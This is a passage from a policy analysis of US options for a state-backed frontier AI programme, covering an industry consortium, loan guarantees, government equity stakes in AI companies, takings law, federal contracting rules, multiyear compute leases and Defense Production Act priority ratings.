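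Benson Pham, a recent political science graduate and the author of the *Hamiltonian Journal* essay, proposes a similar body for AI. It would have three jobs:

1. Coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared access to computers at the national laboratories.
2. Pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as evaluation standards and ways to see how a model works inside.
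3. Award contracts competitively, so that no single company takes over the resources the government supports.

Companies would match the federal money and hold a majority on the board. Like SEMATECH, the consortium could not develop products, so despite its name it would not build AGI. Nor would it be a state-led programme, since the government would neither control training nor acquire a model. Pham gives no budget, but one the size of SEMATECH's would be nearly $600 million a year in today's prices, less than 0.1% of what the four biggest spenders expect to invest in 2026.

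Pham accepts that government programmes often waste money and mentions the delays that followed the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. To limit this, he would release federal money only when the consortium reaches agreed milestones, have outsiders audit it, and make Congress renew it every five years or let it lapse.

He takes most seriously the charge that companies would capture a public programme and steer it towards their own interests. To prevent this, he relies on competition for contracts, independent audits and Defense Department oversight. Audits are a good defence against fraud, but they can't reveal whether a company would have done the same research with its own money. This matters more when industry holds a majority on the board, because the people choosing the projects would gain from having public money pay for their existing research.

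The proposal also undermines its time limit. Pham wants the consortium to build a lasting coalition in Congress by spreading its benefits among states with power lines, defence contractors and research universities, and he describes the five-year vote as a way to reaffirm that coalition. If the plan worked, members of Congress would have strong local reasons to renew the consortium whether or not it was still useful. SEMATECH's subsidy ended because its own board decided to give it up, which happens too rarely to rely on.

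Pham argues that the Genesis Mission has no mechanism for bringing in private industry, but it now has a consortium, which by July included 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies (Department of Energy, 2026). The consortium mostly helps science use AI, so it leaves room for Pham's second job. Evaluation methods are a good subject for shared research because every developer needs them and none gains much by keeping them secret. Training methods are a poor subject because they are a large part of what a frontier developer has to sell. Chip companies, by contrast, could share work on manufacturing equipment and still compete on the chips they designed.

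### An infrastructure bank and the price of a guarantee

The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo proposes a national infrastructure bank to finance large AGI projects with cheap loans, guarantees and investments. Loans are attractive because most borrowers repay, so a loan costs the budget much less than its face value.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Infrastructure Bank* (2026) explains that, under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget records a loan's "subsidy cost", which is the government's estimated long-term loss in today's money. If that cost is 10% of the loan, every $1 that Congress appropriates supports $10 of lending.

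With a loan guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the government promises to cover the loss if the borrower fails. The example below uses invented percentages for a $10 billion guarantee on a data centre and, for simplicity, leaves out interest and payment timing.

| | Steady market | Market expecting a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Amount guaranteed | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of default | 10% | 30% |
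| Share lost after selling the assets | 60% | 80% |
| Expected loss | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Fee from the borrower | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| **Cost in the budget** | **$0.5 billion** | **$2.3 billion** |
| Actual loss if the borrower defaults | $5.9 billion | $7.9 billion |

In the steady market, Congress appropriates $500 million for a $10 billion project. This is the expected loss, but the government will either make $100 million from the fee or lose $5.9 billion. Budgeting for the expected loss works for a lender with hundreds of unrelated borrowers, whose losses come out close to the average. But AI companies' risks are closely linked, because the companies sell to the same customers and rent to one another. A slump that bankrupted one would also lower the price of the second-hand chips that the government hoped to sell. Guarantees for the whole five-gigawatt cluster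 in the middle budget, which costs about $220 billion to build, would need an appropriation of $11 billion at the steady-market rate. If everything failed together, the government could lose more than ten times that.

The other difficulty is additionality, which means whether public support leads to investment that wouldn't have happened anyway. If a guarantee cuts the interest rate on $10 billion of debt from 8% to 5%, the borrower saves $300 million a year. Amazon would build its data centres without that help, so the saving would go to its shareholders. A guarantee is better used for a transmission line that takes a decade to pay for itself, or a new type of reactor that ordinary lenders don't understand. But a bank that had to show low losses might still prefer to back Amazon, because the risk of default is lower.

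The Congressional Research Service lists other drawbacks, including a shortage of suitable projects, political pressure over who gets the loans, and overlap with existing federal lenders. A bank that issued its own bonds would also pay more to borrow than the Treasury does. Members of Congress have proposed infrastructure banks since at least 1983, but Congress has not passed one. All three pending bills would allow loans for energy projects. None names data centres, although one would let the bank add eligible types of infrastructure. A House transport bill would order a two-year study of such a bank.

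The government already has other ways to lend. The AI Now Institute, which wants Congress to supervise such spending more closely, notes that a July 2025 order told the commerce secretary to start giving financial support to data-centre projects. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreigners buy American goods, has a programme for AI exports. The bank has lent about $34 billion of the $135 billion the law allows, so it could lend another $100 billion.

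In all these schemes, taxpayers share the losses if a project fails, but a lender earns only interest and fees however well the project does. The Special Competitive Studies Project would let the bank it proposes buy shares as well, which would give the public part of the profits.

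## Should the government own part of the AI companies?

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both said the public should have shares in AI companies. Sanders wanted half of the largest ones, while Trump's proposal was vaguer. Thierer of the R Street Institute calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and minority stakes "soft", and opposes both. But a gift of 5% differs greatly from a seizure, both in price and in the power it gives the government.

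| Arrangement | Cost to the Treasury | Say over development |
|---|---|---|
| A company donates a minority stake | Nothing | None, unless the deal adds votes or a veto |
| The government buys a minority stake | The market price, or grants it had already promised | Usually little, depending on the contract |
| The government owns a majority | Over half the company's value if it buys, nothing up front if it taxes | Control of the board, if the shares carry normal votes |
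| The government seizes the company | Full market value, which a court may set afterwards | Complete, once Congress has authorised it |

A majority owner could turn a company into a state-led programme, but a 5% shareholder could not.

### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's offer

*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for over a year before the idea became public. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that paid returns to American households. On 5 June President Trump confirmed that he was considering a similar arrangement, in which "pieces could be given to the American public", and said that he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics. Some of the companies hadn't expected this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies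 with government equity talk*.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had proposed that its rivals do the same. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) repeats the story but says Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. Chow's *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (2026) reports that President Trump then spoke of a "contribution" from the companies but gave few details.

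There has been no sign of an agreement since, though private talks may have continued. The government also has nowhere obvious to put the shares. The president ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) in February 2025, but only Congress can create one.

Meanwhile the shares have become more valuable. OpenAI reportedly raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so 5% would now be worth $62.5 billion. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) calls this the biggest stock-market debut of all time. If Anthropic now gave shares away, its new investors would lose part of what they had just bought.

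### Sanders's 50% stake

Sanders published his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would require any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI to hand half of its equity to a public fund within 90 days. A company with 100 shares could do this by issuing another 100 to the fund. The company would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders' combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%.

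The bill covers far more than the frontier developers, because it counts data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion when the bill was introduced. At current prices, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would make up only about a fifth of that.

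The fund would pay out 5% of its value every year. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. (Under the same rule, OpenAI's 5% stake would pay each person about $9.) It's hard to see where the cash would come from, since a share in a loss-making company produces no income. If the fund sold shares instead, it would need to raise more than four times as much as Anthropic's record offering did, every year.

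Sanders's office also promises that if share prices fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The Treasury would lose no money it had paid in, but the fund's half would fall in value like everyone else's, and the payments to households would fall too.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, requires companies to hand over equity "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding, so a founder couldn't keep all the voting shares and give the public the rest. The fund's shares should therefore carry real power, but an owner of exactly half the votes can block a decision and would need at least one more vote to pass one.

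Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days. *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that the AI company could not own shares in the other businesses, lend to them or share directors with them. This might affect AI development more than the tax itself. Amazon and Alphabet can pay for data centres with income from shopping and advertising, but a separate AI company would have to raise that money from investors just after the government had taken half of its stock. Sanders may accept this effect because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

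In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans were in charge. Ortutay looks ahead to a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

### The price of a leading laboratory

Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Scaling up from the offering price gives a value of about $1.66 trillion for the whole company. These are the costs of buying into Anthropic and OpenAI at recent prices, in billions of dollars:

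| | 10% | Just over half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 166 | 830 | 1,660 |
| OpenAI | 125 | 625 | 1,250 |
| **Both** | **291** | **1,455** | **2,910** |

Buying both companies would cost nearly 10% of a year's GDP. A buyer usually has to pay shareholders more than the market price to acquire a whole company, and a 30% premium would raise the cost to about $3.8 trillion. Google DeepMind and xAI have no separate share price, because they belong to Alphabet and SpaceX.

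Building a programme from nothing looks cheaper than buying an existing lab. Three years of the budgets worked out earlier come to $81 billion in the low case, $264 billion in the middle one and $1.17 trillion in the high one. Buying Anthropic alone would cost about six times as much as the middle programme. For that money the government would get mostly rented chips, and it would take on about $900 billion of spending commitments.

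The comparison understates the case for buying a little. A purchase would bring working models, experienced staff and customers, and save most of the two years a new laboratory needs to start up. The government could also sell the shares later. If it borrowed $1.66 trillion at 4%, the interest would be $66 billion a year, less than the middle budget. But the shares would keep their value only if Anthropic kept earning money from customers. If officials closed the commercial business to concentrate on AGI, they would destroy much of what the government had paid for, and key researchers might leave anyway.

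The price could also change a great deal during the negotiations. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, describes a fall over Anthropic's first four trading days larger than a year's spending in the high budget. On 4 December the shares rose 11%, which added about $164 billion to the company's price.

### Would seizure be cheaper?

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He wrote the essay after readers mistook an earlier column for a bailout plan. One reader had told him that France paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, and so as a question of who rules the country. He suggests using the Defense Production Act.

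Seizing the AI companies would cost the government roughly as much as buying them at the market price, so it would save only the premium over that price. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally interpret this as fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. The government can sometimes take the property first and pay later, but it then owes interest as well.

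The president would also need authority from Congress. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The Defense Production Act wouldn't supply that authority today, because the part of the original Act that let the government requisition property, with payment, lapsed in 1953.

Sanders tries to avoid the problem by calling his measure a tax, since courts rarely treat taxes as takings. His bill calls it an excise tax, which Congress doesn't have to divide among the states by population, as the Constitution requires for a "direct" tax. The companies would surely argue that a demand for half their stock is really a direct tax or a taking, and nobody can be confident how the Supreme Court would rule.

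The government could pay much less if it took only a copy of a model. It might still owe something, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But compensation depends on what the owner loses, not what the government gains, and a company that kept its own copy and all its customers might not lose much.

If AI is as dangerous as Ackerman believes, the law also gives the government a better chance of shutting the companies down without compensation than of acquiring them without it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the brewing of beer without compensating a man whose brewery became nearly worthless, though courts do require payment when a regulation goes too far.

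### Shares without votes

Even a very large purchase might not give the government control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the unusual arrangement in Anthropic's October 2026 filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that power only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

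If the government had bought all 980 million shares in Anthropic's November offering at the 4 December price, it would have paid $90 billion, about a year of the middle budget, for 5.4% of the company. It would have had 2.7% of the votes, assuming all shares except the founders' special share vote equally. Even if it had also bought every other ordinary share, the founders could still have outvoted it.

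Intel is the main American precedent. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the chipmaker, at $20.47 each. According to Intel's announcement, the money consisted of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel hadn't yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government therefore got shares in return for money it had already promised.

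The government got no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also has a five-year option to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. This gives Intel a reason to keep its factories. An AI company could accept a similar penalty for moving its models abroad, but terms like Intel's would not let officials stop a training run.

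When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share" at no cost to the Treasury. The share pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could in principle include a veto over training, which would give the government more control than owning $90 billion of Anthropic's ordinary shares.

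### Is it a good idea?

Sanders argues that companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the proceeds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with stakes in AI. Sanders's argument supports paying the people whose work went into the models, but it doesn't show why the share should be half or why all of it should go to Americans. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the comparison with Norway's and Alaska's funds, which invest income from resources that their governments already owned or controlled.

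The government already has something like a non-voting share in every profitable company, because it collects 21% of profits in corporation tax. Of every $100 of profit, $79 is left for shareholders. A 5% stake would entitle the public to about $4 of that, much as if Congress had raised the company's tax rate to 25%. A 50% stake would bring the public's total, including tax, to about $60.

Shares have one advantage over a tax on profits. A company that makes no profit pays little or no corporation tax, even if its owners gain a lot, whereas the government could sell any shares it held in the company at once. This matters if a few AI companies become enormously valuable before they earn much. But the government would have to choose those companies in advance, while a tax would also cover any newcomer that replaced them.

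Ownership might also give the public some authority over AI. Sanders's commission could vote against a dangerous plan without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But it would have to promote both public safety and "financial solvency", and a delay for safety could cost the fund a great deal of money.

DeHaven's main objection is that the government can't be a neutral regulator of a company it partly owns, since it also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. If a safety order cut Anthropic's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the shares would lose about $8 billion, which would be unlikely to change its decision. With half the shares, it would lose $83 billion, nearly as much as the middle programme costs in a year. Corporation tax already gives the government some interest in the companies' profits, so a small donated stake would slightly worsen an existing conflict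 of interest.

Political favour is a more immediate danger with a small stake. Just before its offer was reported, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, which officials lifted two days before the offer was reported. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the proposed stake as a cut that companies would pay to avoid attack. There is no evidence that OpenAI bought any particular decision. But a company that gives shares to the officials who approve its products has an obvious reason to expect something back, which should worry any rival that refuses.

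Critics quoted by The Center Square think Sanders's bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters but kept its American managers or most of its shareholders. However, founders could start new companies in other countries. Investors in a young company with sales approaching $200 million would also know they were about to lose half of their shares, so some of these companies would sell themselves to a bigger one or try to keep their sales just below the limit.

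### Taxing and regulating instead

Thierer would rather use broad taxes and general rules. Congress could pay dividends to households out of a higher corporation tax, or out of a tax on gains in share prices if it wanted the money before the companies made profits. To control the companies, it could pass the draft SAFE AI Act, which wouldn't require the government to own any shares. Congress could then change the tax without weakening the safety rules. Officials regulating the companies also wouldn't have to worry about the value of the public's investment.

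These alternatives need Congress to act, which helps explain why a president might prefer a negotiated gift. Taxes on share gains are also hard to collect, and companies lobby against both regulation and public ownership.

The case for a stake is stronger when a company asks for public money. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion in grants to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, in exchange for shares. The government's stake in GlobalFoundries will reportedly be 1%. If the government is going to subsidise an AI company anyway, taking non-voting shares gives taxpayers part of any success and discourages companies from asking for money they don't need.

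## How would federal contracting have to change?

Unless the government owns the AI companies, it has to work with them through contracts, and most forms of state-led programme would depend on some very large ones. Federal purchasing rules work best for things that officials can describe years ahead, such as a destroyer. The Trump administration has been rewriting the main rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), since April 2025, but the limits that would matter most to a frontier programme are in federal spending laws, which only Congress can change.

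### From requirement to audit

A large purchase under the FAR goes through five stages, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) groups into work before, during and after the award. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

1. *Requirement.* Officials work out what they need, study the market and write a request for proposals.
2. *Competition.* Companies bid, and officials score the bids on the factors they announced.
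3. *Award.* The contract has a fixed price if officials can define the work clearly enough. Otherwise the government usually repays the company's costs and adds a fee.
4. *Protest.* A losing bidder can ask GAO to review the award. GAO has 100 days to decide, and a prompt protest normally stops work in the meantime. The bidder can also sue.
5. *Performance and audit.* Officials check the work, and auditors may examine the company's costs.

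The Pentagon's JEDI cloud-computing contract shows how long federal contracting can take. It was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, an amount a frontier programme could spend in a few weeks or months. The Pentagon asked for bids in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after it first asked for bids.

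Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary FAR contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. Agencies can save time by ordering under an existing contract, but they then have to accept most of its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this to meet a deadline for an AI planning tool, and found that it couldn't require the testing it wanted after the award.

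### Requirements, budgets and pay

Two years is too long when the leading model changes every few months. Officials who specify a particular model or chip will probably receive an outdated one, but vague requirements also cause problems. To move quickly, the Pentagon started Maven, which uses AI to look for possible targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements. Officials later told GAO that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries because the contracts didn't define the deliverables clearly enough.

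A frontier contract could specify results instead, such as an amount of working compute by a certain date or a score on tests that the company hasn't seen. The government would still need people who can write those tests. All five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble getting the data scientists and engineers they needed to define requirements and judge bids.

Congress gives the Pentagon separate funds for research, procurement and maintenance, which officials call the "color of money". A frontier developer's work spans all three at once, because it keeps training a system that people already use. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) writes that software purchases stall for months or fall through because they seem to need three kinds of funds. Mahmood wants Congress to build on a small pilot scheme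 for software by providing "colorless" money for AI, which the Pentagon could spend on any of the three purposes.

This freedom would help a programme that needed to move a few billion dollars from chips to experiments mid-year, but Congress would find it harder to see what it had paid for. The pilot involved small sums, so its success is weak evidence that Congress would accept the same freedom for the middle budget of $88 billion a year.

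Congress also often fails to pass the year's budget on time and passes a stopgap law instead. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* describes the one that runs until 11 December 2026. Under it, agencies can't start any project that had no funding in the previous fiscal year, and the Pentagon can't begin producing anything new. A frontier programme that was ready on 1 October would have waited at least ten weeks. The wait can be much longer, since the armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 under a stopgap, the first time this had happened for a whole year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress can write exceptions into these laws, as it did this time for shipbuilding and the 2030 census, so a programme with enough support could avoid the delay.

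Cost accounting would be harder to avoid. Nobody can reliably price the training of a system that doesn't exist yet, so the government would probably have to reimburse the developer's costs. Contractors paid this way need accounts that follow federal standards, which most commercial companies don't keep. If the same cluster ran government experiments at night and served customers during the day, a frontier developer would also have to decide how much of each chip's cost to charge to the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation exempts commercial products from much of this paperwork, but a model that a company trains only for the state may not qualify as one.

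Federal pay is a more familiar obstacle to recruitment. Mahmood puts the 2025 limits at $195,200 a year for ordinary staff and $250,600 for the most senior officials, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost a researcher far more than the pay cut.

Mahmood would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules, copying an existing Pentagon scheme. A reserve of technologists could also work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the government's new Tech Force in its first month, though it has only 1,000 places. But Mahmood's proposals are for agencies that buy and use AI. A state laboratory with the 4,000 staff in the middle budget would need the allowances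 of 200 agencies to hire everyone this way. It would also have to wait for their security clearances, and changing their pay would not shorten that wait.

### A five-year compute lease

The budget rules matter most when the government makes a long-term commitment. Suppose an agency wants to lease about a gigawatt of AI computing for five years at $10 billion a year. The supplier spends $40 billion on chips and buildings, and recovers $8 billion of that from each year's rent. The other $2 billion covers electricity, staff and profit. If the lease ends early, the supplier can recover half of its unrecovered spending by renting the computers to somebody else. These figures are invented, but they are close to the prices in the earlier budgets.

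If Congress stops the lease after one year, the supplier has yet to recover $32 billion and loses half of that, $16 billion. The loss falls by $4 billion for each additional year the lease runs. The table shows four ways to write the contract, with amounts in billions of dollars. "Budget authority" is permission from Congress to commit money.

| | One year, with four yearly options | Firm five years under ordinary rules | Multiyear contract, cancellation cost set aside | Multiyear contract, cancellation cost not set aside |
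|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget authority at signing | 10 | 50 | 26 | 10 |
| New authority in each later year | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total over five years | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Government's cost if the lease ends after a year | 10 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Who bears the $16 billion loss | Supplier | Government | Government | Government, which still has to find the money |

Under ordinary rules, an agency can't promise money that Congress hasn't yet provided. To sign a firm five-year lease, it would therefore need the full $50 billion at the start, nearly twice the yearly cost of the smallest state-led programme. It can instead sign for one year with an option to renew each year, but then the supplier could lose $16 billion if Congress didn't fund a renewal. A supplier that saw a 25% chance of this after the first year would want about $4 billion extra to compensate, or would prefer another customer,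 such as Anthropic.

Multiyear contracting is a compromise in which the government commits itself for several years but pays from each year's budget. If Congress stops providing the money, the government owes a cancellation charge up to an agreed limit. Civilian agencies generally have to set aside the first year's rent and the expected cost of ending the contract, which total $26 billion here. The possible charge shrinks by $4 billion a year, which frees that money for rent, so each later year needs only $6 billion more. The Pentagon can sometimes leave the charge unfunded if it tells Congress, so it would need only $10 billion at signing. But if the lease ended after a year, taxpayers would still have paid $26 billion for one year of computing.

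A second budget rule could cancel out the advantage. The White House treats a lease as a purchase if it lasts for more than 75% of the asset's useful life, and a purchase needs all its budget authority at the start. A five-year lease of chips that last about five years would count as a purchase. An agency could describe the deal as a cloud service instead, but budget officials might not accept that label if the supplier had built the computers only for the government.

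A long lease also risks locking the government into outdated chips. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, $10 billion would buy nearly three times as much computing in the fifth year as in the first. The government would want the right to swap old chips for new ones, and that right would cost extra.

### Who can sign a multiyear contract?

Agencies can already sign some multiyear contracts, usually for up to five years. To sign one for weapons, officials must expect significant savings, a steady need and a stable design. The Pentagon has a separate power to sign them for services such as specialised training and running bases, but it doesn't obviously extend to computing.

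Congress approves the largest military purchases one product at a time. The latest defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has separate sections for armoured vehicles, infantry vehicles, destroyers and naval refuelling ships. The navy has bought destroyers this way since the 1990s, typically saving several percent because shipyards can plan ahead and order parts in bulk. Destroyers suit the method because their design changes slowly.

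The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants to remove this step for AI. In its 2024 report, it asks Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". The Commission doesn't propose a limit on the length or value of a contract or say who would pay if Congress later withdrew. The second omission is serious because, with five leases like the one above, a future Congress would face an $80 billion bill for ending the programme after a year. Supporters might welcome this protection against a change of government, but it would also make a failing programme expensive to stop.

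Multiyear authority suits a programme's infrastructure and security much better than its choice of AI developer. The need for electricity, buildings and guards will stay fairly steady whatever happens to AI research, so a long commitment is reasonable. But nobody knows which developer will be best in three years. A senior official speaking to GAO compared AI to the early search engines and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves.

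### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, including who owns the results and which costs the government may inspect. Congress first gave this power to the Pentagon's DARPA in 1989 for research, and later extended it to the whole department and to prototypes and production. Between fiscal 2016 and 2024, Pentagon commitments for prototypes and production under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion to more than $18 billion a year, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The middle budget for a state-led programme is nearly five times the 2024 figure.

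A prototype agreement has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- At least one "nontraditional" defence contractor or non-profit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- The companies share the cost.
- A senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

Most AI companies would probably qualify as "nontraditional", since the category isn't limited to small firms and GAO includes Microsoft in it. The larger attraction is that the Pentagon can order production from a company without another competition, provided it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds.

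In July 2025 the Pentagon used these agreements to bring in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to speed up its use of advanced AI. It could spend up to $200 million under each agreement but did not promise to spend that much. The full $800 million would cover about three days of the middle budget. The $200 million limit on each agreement is roughly what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026.

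The method was sensible for buying AI that already exists. The Pentagon could compare four rivals without committing to one for years. But the companies already had models and other customers, so awards of this size would not have given officials control over when training started or stopped. The awards show that the Pentagon can sign up the leading developers quickly, but they are little evidence of whether the same kind of agreement would work for a programme a hundred times larger. They also didn't settle what the department could do with the models, which later caused a serious dispute with Anthropic.

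GAO's evidence on larger projects is mixed. Of the 18 weapon programmes it reviewed that had used prototype agreements, ten had switched to FAR contracts or planned to do so before production, though this sample can't be generalised to all such programmes. Army officials had wanted to continue with other transaction agreements on some projects, but their superiors told them the projects were too expensive for that. One of the largest production agreements, with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, was originally worth up to $21.9 billion. The headsets had technical problems, which the agreement neither caused nor prevented, and by April 2025 the army had committed only about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition.

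Mahmood wants Congress to give every agency this power for AI. Only some civilian agencies have it now. Mahmood cites the Department of Homeland Security as one that received it, but GAO notes that the department's authority lapsed in October 2024. Mahmood's change wouldn't be needed for a state-led programme under the Pentagon. It would matter more if a new civilian agency led the programme or several departments shared the work.

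### Government sites run by contractors

The government could also pay a contractor to run a government-owned laboratory, as it does at Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore. The Manhattan Project worked similarly. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The FAR has special rules for these contracts, and the government usually repays the contractor's costs. The staff aren't federal employees, so federal pay limits don't apply to them. In 2025 a contractor could charge the government up to about $670,000 a year for one person's pay, with exceptions possible for scientists and engineers who are hard to find. The most sought-after AI researchers earn far more than that, but the contractor could pay the difference itself. Much of the Department of Energy's money stays available until it is spent, so if chips arrive late, the programme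 needn't lose the money to pay for them.

This arrangement would most clearly make a programme state-led, because the government would own the computers and could decide what to train on them. It would be slower, unless the computers went to an existing laboratory. The department also has a poor record on cost. GAO put its contract management on the list of high-risk programmes in 1990, and parts of it have stayed there since.

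### Promises to buy

With an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy something if a company can make it. In July 2020, for example, it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine, but only after regulators approved the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses. Pfizer therefore took the risk that the vaccine wouldn't work.

Covid vaccines were unusually well suited to this instrument. They had to pass an independent test that wasn't designed for the contract, whereas no regulator certifies AGI. Officials would have to define success in advance, and a company with $100 billion at stake would have a strong reason to train its model to pass their test rather than to be broadly capable. The government would also have no say over the training, so this instrument alone couldn't produce a state-led programme. It would work better for chips, electrical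 transformers or secure servers, which officials can count and inspect.

One legal basis is Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which allows purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand industries that national defence needs. The sums are usually small. Support for any one industrial shortage needs an act of Congress once it totals more than $50 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A programme on the middle budget would spend that much in about five hours. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would remove the need for a separate act and instead have officials notify Congress when support exceeds $100 million. Congress would still have to provide the money.

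### What a DX rating does to other customers

Under Title I of the DPA, defence orders can carry one of two priority ratings. A DO order comes before any unrated order, and a DX order comes before both. The Pentagon keeps DX for a handful of its most urgent programmes.

Suppose a manufacturer can ship 100 racks of AI servers a month. It has promised 20 to defence customers with DO ratings and 80 to cloud companies. The Pentagon then places a DX order for 90 racks a month:

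| Customer | Racks before | Racks after |
|---|---|---|
| DX programme | 0 | 90 |
| Defence customers with DO ratings | 20 | 10 |
| Cloud companies | 80 | 0 |

The manufacturer has to accept the rated order if it can fill it, and can't charge more than it would charge another customer for the same thing. It also has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the makers of cables and cooling equipment rearrange their deliveries too. The law protects companies that break other contracts to obey a rating, so the cloud companies normally can't sue the manufacturer for being late and have to bear the cost of the delay themselves.

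The rating can't compel a factory in Taiwan, although Nvidia would have to fill the order first from the chips it received. It also doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government can't use it to draft researchers.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants the defence secretary to give DX, the top priority rating, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". That wording is much broader than it needs to be. A priority is useful only if few orders have it. If the programme's orders for chips, servers, transformers and turbines all outranked everything else, missile programmes with lower ratings would have to wait for parts, and so would power companies and hospitals. If many AI orders had the top rating, they would compete with one another, and suppliers would again have to choose between orders of equal rank. A rating for one named programme, covering a list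 of scarce parts, would do what the commission wants with less delay for everyone else.

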